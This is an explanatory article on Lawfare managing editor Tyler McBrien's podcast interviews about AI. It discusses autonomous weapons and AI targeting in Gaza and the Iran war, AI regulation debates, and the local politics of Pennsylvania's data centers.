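# Tyler McBrien's Lawfare podcast interviews on artificial intelligence

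## Who Tyler McBrien is and how Lawfare covers AI

Tyler McBrien is the managing editor of Lawfare, a nonprofit publication on national security, law and policy, and one of several editors who take turns hosting its daily podcast. Between 2024 and 2026 he hosted at least three interviews on artificial intelligence. He spoke with Lauren Kahn about autonomous weapons, with three researchers from the institute Data & Society about Pennsylvania's AI data centers, and with the law professor Chinmayi Sharma about automated immigration enforcement. All three interviews are about what happens when a government or company uses AI, or builds the infrastructure for it, in a particular place. Other Lawfare hosts have covered the rules for developing AI models.

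### Lawfare, its podcasts and McBrien's job

Benjamin Wittes, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, is Lawfare's editor in chief, and Natalie Orpett is its executive editor. Its senior editors include Alan Rozenshtein, Kate Klonick and Kevin Frazier, who all hold posts at law schools and host episodes on AI.

Lawfare's main podcast is Lawfare Daily, in which a staff member interviews an official, scholar, journalist or colleague on weekdays. The show took that name in 2024, and the Kahn interview, from March of that year, carries the older title, the Lawfare Podcast. Two other shows on Lawfare's *Podcasts* page cover AI. Scott Anderson hosts Rational Security, a weekly panel on the news, with a changing group of colleagues that often includes McBrien. Rozenshtein and Frazier are the main hosts of Scaling Laws, a series on AI law and policy.

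McBrien has a master's degree in international relations from the University of Chicago. According to Lawfare's *Tyler McBrien* profile, he worked as an editor with the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, and as a Princeton in Africa fellow with Equal Education in South Africa. Atmos' *Tyler McBrien* profile lists freelance work for the Brennan Center for Justice, the Solutions Journalism Network and Tactical Tech. According to The Intercept's *Tyler McBrien* biography, he has written for outlets including the New York Times, The Atlantic and Foreign Policy, and had a Law & Justice Journalism Project fellowship in 2024–25.

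McBrien joined Lawfare between February and the start of July 2022. On 31 January, Orpett (2022) advertised for a managing editor in *Come Work With Us*. By 6 July, when Jurecic, Anderson and McBrien (2022) released *The "Life After Cassidy" Edition* of Rational Security, Lawfare was introducing McBrien as its new managing editor. He was already hosting by 1 July, when the podcast ran his conversation with the architect Maksym Rokmaniko and the writer Linda Kinstler about Babyn Yar, the site of Nazi mass murders in Kyiv, according to the episode description in Lawfare's feed.

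The job Orpett advertised is mostly editing. The managing editor runs submissions and the publication schedule, helps manage associate editors and interns, and asks contributors for articles to fill gaps in Lawfare's coverage. Far down the list of duties is contributing to podcasts "on topics of need or particular expertise". Under that wording, a managing editor could host an episode either because they chose the subject or because Lawfare needed a host.

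McBrien's interviews in his first summer were not about AI. In August 2022, according to episode descriptions in Lawfare's feed, he interviewed Daniel Bessner on the future of American foreign policy and Elliot Ackerman, a former Marine and CIA officer, on the end of the war in Afghanistan. Lawfare ran an AI episode that month, about a drug-discovery program that could design thousands of toxic molecules within hours, but the associate editor Tia Sewell hosted it.

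McBrien is credited as the host of the AI interviews. Lawfare makes its podcasts with the audio company Goat Rodeo, and Jen Patja, whose name comes last in many of the bylines, helps edit them. McBrien does have a production credit on *Escalation* (2025), a narrative history of relations between the United States and Ukraine. Wittes has written in Lawfare that he asked McBrien and Anastasiia Lapatina, a friend in Kyiv, to co-host it, and the notes to a bonus episode in Lawfare's feed for the series list both of them in its "reporting and production team".

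### Governing how AI is built and how it is used

Some rules on AI apply to developers. They may require a developer to test a model before release, meet a standard of care, or get a license to train or sell the model. Other rules apply to those who use the technology, such as an army choosing targets, a police force, or an agency buying software. Decisions about where a company may build a data center fit this second group a little awkwardly, since data centers are used to train models as well as run them. But the officials who make those decisions deal with local land, power and water, and have no say over how a model works.

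California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, is an example of a law on building AI. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed its terms in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*. The bill covered models whose training passed a threshold of computing power or cost, and it also treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (training an existing model further) as a developer. Before training, a developer would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place and be able to shut the whole model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparable. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. From 2026, an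 outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Rozenshtein described the core of the bill as something like a negligence or product-liability regime that the state could enforce before anyone was harmed, and Frazier thought that was a fair reading.

One attraction of such a law is that a state can watch a few large developers more easily than everyone who uses their products. But a developer cannot foresee every use. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made this point about open-source models, whose weights (the numbers that define what a model can do) anyone can download. Unlike OpenAI, which can see what people ask ChatGPT, Meta cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded and retrained, so it would have carried a legal risk it could do little to control. Ball also doubted that anyone knew what "reasonable care"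 would mean in practice for a technology changing so fast.

Tests also become harder to rely on when a regulator uses them to approve models. In the summer of 2026 the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American brokerage firms. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed rival designs, one closer to aviation regulation and the other to nuclear governance. In *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*, Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed what any such body would need to be credible. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST, said that it would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time". Tabassi argued that once a test decides whether a model may go on the market, developers start training toward the test. When the regulator announces that a model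 has passed, the public takes this to mean that the model is safe.

Rules on use avoid some of this, because nobody has to predict everything that a model might do. They specify what a particular agency may do with a particular tool, to whom, and who is responsible for the result. They can cover a cheap scoring program as easily as a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Their weakness is that a defense ministry, a city council and a court each control only a small part of the rules, while a vendor (a private company that sells technology or data to a government) may deal with all of them at once.

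The two kinds of rule overlap when a developer sets terms for its customers. Early in 2026 Anthropic objected to any use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and its relationship with the Pentagon collapsed. CNAS's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an interview from a Washington defense think tank, discusses the dispute and mentions reports that the military used Anthropic's technology anyway at the start of the war in Iran.

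### Decision-support systems and automation bias

Much of the argument about how AI is used concerns decision-support systems, which recommend a target, a person or an action to a human who formally decides. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

Suppose a county welfare office buys a program that scores benefit claims for likely fraud. The program flags one claim because the claimant gave two addresses in a year. A letter in the file from the claimant's old landlord explains the move. The caseworker, who has sixty flagged claims to clear by evening, sees a score of 94 out of 100 and suspends the payment without opening the letter. The office has complied with any rule that requires human approval, even though the caseworker relied entirely on the score. A law like SB 1047 would not have helped, because it would cover only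 models that cost far more to train. Giving caseworkers fewer files might help, and so might requiring them to note any evidence against the score before acting on it.

Something close to this has happened in American policing. After a bad face recognition match, police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes her case and that of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months behind bars for an assault he did not commit. It counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States as of March 2026. These arrests show that police sometimes act on a match despite contrary evidence, but they are little help in estimating how often, because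 the count leaves out bad matches that officers checked and discarded.

In war, the stakes are higher and the evidence is harder to get. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* is an interview with Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. According to the interview, the real risk comes less from killer drones than from generals who trust their dashboards too much. In a Lawfare interview with Anderson, Vox correspondent Joshua Keating asked what it means to have a human in the loop if all of that human's information comes from AI. Keating was nevertheless more worried about nuclear weapons than about the AI attached to them, and thought the political and technical tools that have prevented nuclear war for 80 years could keep working.

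### Who hosts what

McBrien's colleagues hosted the Lawfare episodes on regulating AI models. In *Itsiq Benizri on the EU AI Act*, from February 2024, Eugenia Lostri, then a Lawfare fellow in technology policy, talked with Benizri, a Brussels lawyer, about how governments and businesses should prepare for the law. Rozenshtein hosted the discussion of the SB 1047 veto that October. Klonick hosted the August 2026 conversation on a US regulator, with three guests who had just written for the Council on Foreign Relations about the FINRA plan. Scaling Laws regularly covers these subjects in interviews with people who develop, regulate or adopt AI.

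McBrien's three known AI interviews are all about how AI is used, while Lawfare's law professors cover both how it is built and how it is used. Klonick interviewed Steve Feldstein for Lawfare about AI on the battlefield in the Iran war. Rozenshtein talked with Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, about her book *The Double Black Box*, which is about how a democracy can hold its government to account for opaque AI inside secret programs. That episode is also in Lawfare's main feed. Frazier and Rozenshtein have covered data centers too, and their guest in Lawfare's *All Things Data Centers with Andy Masley* disputes common claims about water use, land use, electricity rates and the effects on local communities. Three interviews are too few to show whether McBrien's focus reflects his interests or just scheduling.

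### What an interview can show about its host

A Lawfare byline lists host, guest and editor together, as in *Governing the Use of Autonomous Weapons and AI in Warfare* (McBrien, Kahn and Patja, 2024). The episode description distinguishes their roles. McBrien is described as sitting down with three researchers in *A Trip Through Pennsylvania's Nascent AI Data Center Industry* (September 2025), and with Sharma in *The Dangers of Privatized, Automated Immigration Enforcement* (McBrien, Sharma and Patja, 2026). The transcript of the Sharma episode confirms this, since McBrien opens by giving his own name and title and then the guest's. Bylines and descriptions like these identify the three AI interviews, but the feed has more than two thousand episodes, so there may be others.

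An interview is better evidence about the guest than about the host. It shows which subject got most of an hour, what the host asked, and which claims the host challenged or let stand. But the host may not believe what a question implies. Interviewers raise objections to hear the reply, and they ask for basic facts they already know because listeners may not. Episode titles are no more reliable. "The Dangers of Privatized, Automated Immigration Enforcement" contains a judgment, but a title can just as easily reflect the guest's argument or an editor's wording.

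Hosts sometimes state their views outright. In the SB 1047 episode, Rozenshtein said he liked open-source AI "almost on kind of ideological grounds" and asked, in what he called a leading question, whether the bill would in effect ban advanced open-source models. Such remarks are fair evidence of what a host thinks. They are more common on panels, where people are expected to give opinions, and Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* listing includes an edition of Rational Security with McBrien on the panel. Lawfare generates its transcripts automatically and warns that they may contain errors, so an interpretation of what McBrien says in an interview is weak if it depends on a single word.

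## 2022 to 2024: autonomous weapons and AI in war

McBrien's interview with Lauren Kahn came out on 1 March 2024, nearly five months into Israel's air war in Gaza. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets there, over 300 a day. The Israeli military said an AI system called the Gospel had helped choose many of them. McBrien and colleagues point out in the episode's description that armies had used AI on the battlefield before, but that the high number of civilian casualties in Gaza worried many people.

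Kahn is a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where she studies AI in national security. She and McBrien discussed how militaries use AI-enabled weapons and are likely to use them, what rules exist, and a few nightmare scenarios. Kahn preferred confidence-building measures and other incremental steps to an outright ban, and she was hopeful that militaries could use AI responsibly. Lawfare's page for the episode has no transcript, and the description lists subjects rather than McBrien's questions. The episode is McBrien's only known AI interview from 2022 to 2024.

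### Proposing targets and attacking them

*Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can attack people or objects with no further human involvement once someone has switched it on. The Gospel is a decision-support system, and a person has to approve each strike, so it does not fit that definition.

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, used Israeli statements and press reports to work out how the Gospel probably operates. The software searches intelligence services' records on a militant, which include satellite images, phone data and informants' reports, for a building that appears repeatedly, and recommends it. In Gaza, that building was very likely to be the militant's family home. An analyst should then check whether it is a lawful target. The Israeli academics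 Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan say lawyers and senior intelligence officers then review the recommendation, and Mimran says they sometimes reject it. Planners choose a bomb and estimate the harm to civilians, a commander authorizes the strike, and a pilot carries it out.

Before activating an autonomous weapon, people set what it may attack, where and for how long. Its sensors then scan the area, and its software compares what they detect with a target profile. If the two match, the weapon fires without anyone approving that particular target. At least 30 countries have air and missile defenses with autonomous modes like this, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, and armies have used partly autonomous weapons for limited defensive purposes since the 1980s.

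People can refuse any target recommended by the Gospel, an Israeli military system, so the danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust software too readily. RUSI, a British defense think tank, has looked at Maven, the American military's targeting platform. Its paper *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and software work at different speeds, the software can end up determining the decisions. An autonomous weapon leaves no time for review, so the safeguards have to be testing beforehand and limits on where a commander may use it. A treaty against weapons that choose their own targets would not cover the Gospel, because people decide whether to act on its recommendations.

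### Kahn's case for incremental steps

Rival states use confidence-building measures to share information and make their military behavior more transparent, so that neither side misreads the other. States began using them in the Cold War. The measures do not usually require states to give up weapons. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) proposed confidence-building measures as a model for managing the risks of military AI.

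AI adds new ways for a war to start by accident. A system can malfunction, or an officer can use a working system badly and make a crisis worse. A government may also be unable to tell whether a rival's drone crossed a border on orders or because of its software, and may respond to an attack that nobody intended.

Kahn's own proposal is about accidents of this sort. In March 2023 a Russian fighter jet struck an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, after dumping fuel and flying in front of it. American operators controlled the drone throughout. But Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* that future systems may have nobody in control, and that states have no protocol for an accident involving one. She called for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the rules that American and Soviet leaders set in the 1970s for unplanned encounters between their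 navies. It would set basic guidelines, a way to assign responsibility, and a procedure for governments to back down after an accident. Kahn thought the time was right because armies were starting to use AI while its eventual military form was still uncertain enough to influence.

Such an agreement would fill a gap. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian jet's maneuvers would have violated the existing agreement on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had had a crew. The idea has also attracted some philanthropic interest. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, which includes notes from a workshop on these measures, opens with a standoff in the South China Sea in which China and the United States have both deployed uncrewed systems.

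Governments can also take incremental steps on their own. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before fielding. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally nonbinding document that asks other governments to make similar commitments. Governments that endorse it promise to test military AI rigorously, train its users to guard against automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

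Both documents are public, so other states can see what rules the United States says it follows, but they cannot easily check whether it does. Confidence-building measures for AI generally have this weakness. Inspectors can count missiles, but according to an article in Lawfare, possession of AI reveals little about what a state intends to do with it, which makes lying easier. Kahn's incidents agreement is meant only for encounters between rival militaries, so it would not help civilians under bombardment in Gaza.

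### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. One of the main arguments for a ban is that if a weapon picks the wrong target and kills civilians, a court may find nobody to punish, because the commander may not have been able to foresee the error and the programmer did not intend it. Another is that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because a small group could launch thousands of them without needing thousands of operators. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who wrote the article in Issues in Science and Technology, has long argued this. A directive on human judgment in one country's army does not address that risk.

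Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes policymakers who support a treaty but think that overly modest measures can prevent stronger ones later. For instance, a government that has endorsed a voluntary declaration can cite it as a reason not to sign a treaty.

Kahn's interview contains part of a reply. In a passage that CSET quoted from McBrien and colleagues, she said it was important to discuss these systems in the context of their use because they vary so widely. Her examples ranged from drones that fly alongside human pilots to tools for surveillance and targeting, and she said some might be commercial products adapted for military use. A ban needs a definition that separates the weapons it forbids from missile defenses, civilian drones and targeting software, and governments have argued about definitions for years. The day before the interview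 came out, the defense analyst Paul Scharre raised in Foreign Affairs the more practical objection that a wholesale ban was unrealistic, but he saw many narrower rules that governments could adopt.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to define, and it would not cover missile defenses. Kahn's better argument is that accidents will happen with or without a treaty, and that states can agree on how to handle them before they agree on what to forbid. That is a good reason to start with an incidents agreement, but a weak reason not to negotiate a ban afterward.

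### The reports on Lavender

In April 2024, a month after the interview, +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported on another Israeli system, Lavender, which recommends people as targets, whereas the Gospel recommends buildings. As Elliott reconstructs it, intelligence officers specify the attributes of a Hamas member, and the software finds Palestinians who match. If the attributes are broad, such as being a man of fighting age with some connection to Hamas's administration, a match is weak evidence that someone is a lawful target. The two publications, citing Israeli intelligence sources, reported that the military had loosened the criteria early in the war, that Lavender had produced 37,000 potential targets, and that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each before approving it.

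The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. According to Elliott, the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He also noted the Israeli air force's announcement that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. He guessed that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time, which would have given each of them less than 17 minutes per target. He concluded that Israeli officials were describing how the tools were supposed to work, while the newspapers' sources were describing how people used them in the first weeks.

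In a comment under the essay, a former military lawyer named Cox wrote that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott had relied too readily on anonymous sources. Both objections have some merit, since the number of lawyers is a guess and the 20-second figure comes from anonymous sources. The figure for the pace of the strikes, however, comes from the Israeli air force.

### What an army needs for AI targeting

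By 2026 the United States was hitting targets at a similar rate. *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, gives the White House's figure of 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The military relied heavily on Maven, Palantir's software for moving a target from identification to an approved strike. The total does not show how many of the targets Maven found, or how many would have escaped without it.

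Steve Feldstein, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks few countries will be able to copy this soon. He explained why in *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026). An army needs constant surveillance, because commanders and missile batteries move. It needs image recognition trained for the terrain. While the US military was developing Maven, models with a 70 percent success rate in places like Afghanistan fell below 30 percent in places like the Philippines. It also needs storage for the data. Israel was intercepting around a million Palestinian phone calls a day when it ran out of space on its own servers and turned to Microsoft's in the Netherlands and Ireland. Finally, an army needs software that presents the results to a commander, and the aircraft or missiles to act on them.

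Feldstein expected the next such systems to appear in countries with money and dangerous neighbors, and named the United Arab Emirates as a likely case. Drones have spread much faster. Within a couple of decades, $30 million American aircraft gave way to $500 quadcopters carrying simple explosives, and some drones in Ukraine can already use computer vision to lock on to a target after losing contact with their operator. He thought this kind of autonomy would spread long before anything like Maven.

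If he is right, the two technologies need different policies. Only a few governments can run a system like Maven, so they could plausibly agree on how to use one, and Feldstein thought export controls on infrastructure could slow poorer states. Cheap autonomous drones are closer to what Russell fears, and sharing information between governments does little to stop an armed group that can buy the parts. Feldstein was less sure what to do about human control. He doubted that a 70-second review was meaningful oversight, and he had no ready answer for how the laws of war should apply.

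### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In October 2026 Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that they negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. That month 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, took the vote as a sign of broad support for international controls.

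The convention's review conference in Geneva did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), and the United States wanted voluntary norms. On 21 November the delegates told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that whether it is binding will be decided only after the drafting (*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

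Twelve years of talks without a treaty somewhat support Kahn's preference for smaller steps. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favored a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and those states could write a treaty outside those talks, as governments did with landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States, whose forces met over the Black Sea, unless they joined.

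## 2025: the local effects of AI data centers

In September 2025 McBrien interviewed three researchers who had made several trips across Pennsylvania over the previous year, asking people in old industrial towns what they expected from AI data centers. Data centers are warehouses full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water. Maia Woluchem, an urban planner by training, directs the Trustworthy Infrastructures program at Data & Society. Livia Garofalo is an anthropologist on the team, and Joan Mukogosi, who grew up in Pittsburgh, had just left the team to do a PhD. They doubted that data centers would bring these towns the kind of jobs that steel once had, and Woluchem thought the rush to build was leaving residents little say.

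### The trips

The first trip was a five-day drive from New York City to Pittsburgh in November 2024. In Bethlehem the researchers met Don Young, 87, who had worked for Bethlehem Steel for 56 years. The company once employed 30,000 people there, around 40 percent of the town's population at its peak. The furnaces shut down in 1995, and warehouses now fill the valley. In Data & Society's *Digital Infrastructures, Material Consequences*, Young says that he misses the mill every day, though lung disease killed many of his union friends. He says that Bethlehem Steel's executives lived in town and wanted it to be nice, but that nobody knows who owns the warehouses.

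On the second trip they went to Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant near Harrisburg where one reactor partly melted down in 1979. The other reactor ran until 2019. *In Pennsylvania, a Nuclear Revival for an Uncertain AI Future* (Garofalo, Mukogosi and Woluchem, 2025) reports that its owner, Constellation Energy, plans to restart it by 2028 and sell all its output to Microsoft for two decades. Eric Epstein, who chairs the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, met them in a half-empty mall and predicted that data centers would look like the mall in twenty years. At Kuppy's, the diner where officials held press conferences during the accident, one of the owners hoped the plant would bring back some business.

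Fieldwork like this can show how residents think about a project. Some people in eastern Pennsylvania, for instance, compared a data center with a prison and preferred the data center. A poll asking only whether they wanted a data center would not have shown this. But the researchers cannot say how common such views are, because they chose whom to visit, and their contacts included a campaigner, several archivists and Mukogosi's uncle. Interviews also cannot measure the net economic effect. That would take figures on jobs, taxes and electricity prices, before and after, from towns with data centers and similar towns without them, and many of the projects did not exist yet.

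### What McBrien asked

McBrien began by asking why the team had chosen Pennsylvania and what they had seen. Woluchem said they wanted to know what changes when AI infrastructure arrives in places with a long history of industrial growth and decline. McBrien then asked Garofalo what "AI infrastructure" covers and what companies had built or planned. She said that to many residents a data center is a vague idea and the building looks like any other warehouse.

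In his third question, McBrien told a hopeful story in which the state that built the country's infrastructure in the past gets to build it again. He immediately called the story overly optimistic and asked how it fit with what his guests had seen. Woluchem replied that most of the promised jobs were temporary, and that Bethlehem's robber barons had at least lived in town and built the library. McBrien joked that things must be bad if people were nostalgic for robber barons. He asked Mukogosi whether the choice between a data center and an immigration detention center was a false one. She did not answer directly, but said that towns with many problems were hearing that data centers were the solution.

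McBrien next asked about Three Mile Island and the environment. Garofalo repeated the common claim that ten ChatGPT queries use half a liter of water, but argued that the effects had to be studied in particular places, such as the Susquehanna River, which industry has used for more than a century. McBrien then read out a remark by Epstein about how many environmental landmarks and catastrophes Pennsylvania has had. Woluchem said the team had found it hard to reconcile federal accounts of the 1979 accident, which describe a limited release of radiation, with residents' accounts of nosebleeds and cancers. McBrien also read out Epstein's remark that America was fighting an AI war against China in Pennsylvania. Mukogosi had often heard this from politicians and investors, but residents talked about jobs and local investment.

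McBrien said that the stories of industrial renewal and a race with China both served to push through deregulation, and asked what that meant in practice. Woluchem said that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would make it very hard for states and towns to regulate land use and environmental effects, though she could not recall the wording. *Data Centers Aren't the Future of American Prosperity*, a brief she had co-written that summer (Kneese and Woluchem, 2025), says that the administration had opened federal land to data centers and loosened permit requirements.

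McBrien also said during this exchange that he might be wrong, but his impression was that people talk least about the most tangible part of the AI industry, its infrastructure. By the following summer this was no longer true in Pennsylvania, where data centers had become a major election issue.

McBrien asked whether any communities had successfully pushed back. Woluchem mentioned victories in southern states without naming one, and described zoning rules that limit the size of buildings. McBrien also asked about the history and demands of the People's AI Action Plan, civil society groups' response to the federal plan. Woluchem credited the AI Now Institute with leading it but did not say what it called for. He ended by asking where the team would go next and whom they remembered best. When Garofalo mentioned public classes on AI, McBrien remarked that some of the most powerful people making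 decisions about AI don't quite understand it either.

### Investment and jobs

Supporters of the projects can point to large investments. At a July 2025 summit in Pittsburgh attended by President Trump, politicians promoted $90 billion of new investment in AI and energy in Pennsylvania. *Pennsylvania's Power* (Sum and Woluchem, 2026) lists Amazon's $20 billion plan for two counties, a $15 billion project in Carlisle and a $6 billion project in Lancaster. Pennsylvania exports more electricity than any other state. Its governor, Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, declared it "all in" on AI. The Pittsburgh Technology Council expected the state's data center capacity to grow from 186 megawatts to more than 7,196 by 2036, according to *Pennsylvania Faces Fight Over Who Controls Data Center Siting* (Development Docket, 2026).

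The job figures are less reliable. Daily Times' *Cheers, angst as US nuclear plant Three Mile Island to reopen* cites an estimate by the state's building trades council that restarting the reactor would bring 3,400 jobs and $3 billion in tax revenue. The council's members stand to get some of the work, and the estimate is for the power plant rather than Microsoft's data centers, which are elsewhere.

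Woluchem told McBrien that most of the jobs companies discuss are in construction. Permanent jobs are few, she said, and often go to contractors or people from outside the town. A data center proposed in North Coventry Township would have employed six people. It was a single three-story building, so it is a poor guide to employment at Amazon's campuses, but even a much larger center would employ far fewer people than Bethlehem Steel did. Her argument is weaker for construction workers. If companies build even a fraction of what they have proposed, a union electrician could go from one site to the next for years.

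The state also gives up revenue, because it charges no sales tax on data center equipment. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Data Center Regulation (Or Not) in Pennsylvania*, John Quigley, a former state environment secretary, cites official projections that the annual cost will rise from $41 million in 2024–25 to $517 million in 2030–31, for a total of about $1.9 billion over the seven years. The state might not have collected all of that money without the exemption, since some companies would have built elsewhere. The state House voted overwhelmingly to repeal the exemption, but the repeal died in the Senate. Huangpu (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Up Transparency for Data Centers, Leave $2B Tax Exemption Untouched* that the July 2026 budget did not change the exemption.

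### Electricity and water

Mukogosi asked what being a soldier in the AI race would mean for someone's daily life, such as a higher electricity bill or undrinkable water. There is more evidence about bills than about water. The average electricity bill in Pennsylvania has risen 20.6 percent since 2024, according to Quigley. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is high. Quigley attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four main auctions to data centers. These figures show that the costs of data centers reach well beyond the towns that approve them, but not how much of the rise in a household's bill is due to data centers.

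Epstein worried that data centers were taking energy off the grid. This is not a strong objection to the Three Mile Island deal, because the reactor has been idle since 2019, so households would not lose power they now have. It applies better to Meta's plan, announced in January 2026, to buy electricity from nuclear plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio.

Supporters accept that costs are a problem. The *EDCAI Roadmap* (2025) from Team Pennsylvania, a public-private partnership that Shapiro co-chairs, recommends dividing the cost of new infrastructure fairly and running data centers flexibly, which can mean using less power at peak times. It warns that the industry could otherwise lose its "social license".

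Data on water use is poor. Project Hazelnut, a 1,300-acre campus planned in Hazle Township, is estimated to use nearly 2.8 million gallons a day. With the 2026 budget, lawmakers passed only one data center measure, which requires any center using more than 10 megawatts to disclose its energy and water use each year. Quigley points out that this doesn't cover the water used by the power plants that supply the centers.

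### Preemption of local zoning

In most states counties do most of the zoning, but in Pennsylvania more than 2,500 cities, boroughs and townships do it. State law requires them to allow for every legal use of land, so they cannot ban data centers outright, but they can turn down particular projects. In November 2025, two months after the interview, Hazle Township's supervisors unanimously rejected Project Hazelnut, which Shapiro had promoted as part of a program to speed up permits. An opponent noted that the land was not zoned for data centers. The developer appealed, and the case was still in court the following spring.

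Sum and Woluchem's brief, published in April 2026, counts more than 30 data center bills in the legislature and opposes preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. It singles out four bills:

- HB 502 would create a state board that could override local zoning for large power plants and energy storage.
- SB 939 would speed up permits for data centers. It would also have limited local zoning, but an amendment had already removed that part.
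- SB 991 would let developers start building on preapproved sites with an engineer's certification, before they had state permits.
- HB 2151 would have a state body write a model zoning ordinance, which towns could ignore.

Only HB 502 clearly overrides local zoning, and it covers energy projects rather than data centers. The brief argues that the other three weaken environmental review and pressure towns to adopt standard rules. That pressure could be real, since Development Docket warns that courts might treat a model ordinance as the benchmark for reasonableness, making stricter local rules harder to defend. Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Uniformity vs. Authority* (2026) describes a more direct threat, a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Center Act. It would give a town 30 days to process a use permit and 120 days for a conditional use, with automatic approval if the town missed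 the deadline.

Sum and Woluchem argue that local governments know their communities best. But Woluchem also told McBrien how hard it is for a town outside Scranton to take on a company investing $20 billion, which is a good argument for state rules. Zoning also doesn't address regional electricity prices. A state can set minimum standards and still let towns refuse a project, and the brief asks for binding state standards on transparency and the environment.

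### Shapiro's order and the 2026 election

In February 2026 Shapiro proposed the GRID standards, under which developers would pay for their own power, conserve water, hire locally and consult residents in exchange for tax breaks and faster permits. Sum and Woluchem wanted the standards to be mandatory. In June the House passed HB 2650 to write GRID into law, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Three data center bills headed to state Senate* (2026). Shapiro said the Senate refused to hold a vote, according to FOX 29's *Gov. Shapiro signs executive order putting guardrails on Pennsylvania data centers* (2026).

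On 18 August he signed an executive order instead. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order* (2026), the state's environment department will now issue no permit to a new data center project until it has all its local approvals. If a developer signs a binding commitment to the GRID standards, the department will review its applications as they come in. A developer can still refuse, but must then get every local approval before the review starts and receives no sales tax exemption. The order covers only data centers over 25 megawatts, and only permit applications submitted after it took effect (Robinson, *DEP Update*).

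The order also prohibits nondisclosure agreements for data center projects. Woluchem had complained to McBrien that residents might hear about a deal ten minutes before the public hearing, without learning which company was involved. The state also published a map of the proposals it knew about. Public databases listed more than 100 proposals, but only 15 developers had applied for a state permit and five had all the permits for their first phase, so the number of proposals is a poor guide to how many data centers companies will build.

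A Quinnipiac poll in July found that nearly three-quarters of Pennsylvania voters would oppose an AI data center in their community, according to *Data centers are ‘redefining’ midterm races across Pennsylvania* (White, 2026). Stacy Garrity, Shapiro's Republican opponent, called for a temporary moratorium, and data centers featured in the campaigns for at least 20 legislative seats. The pollster Chris Borick doubted that the issue would raise turnout much, but thought it could matter in close races.

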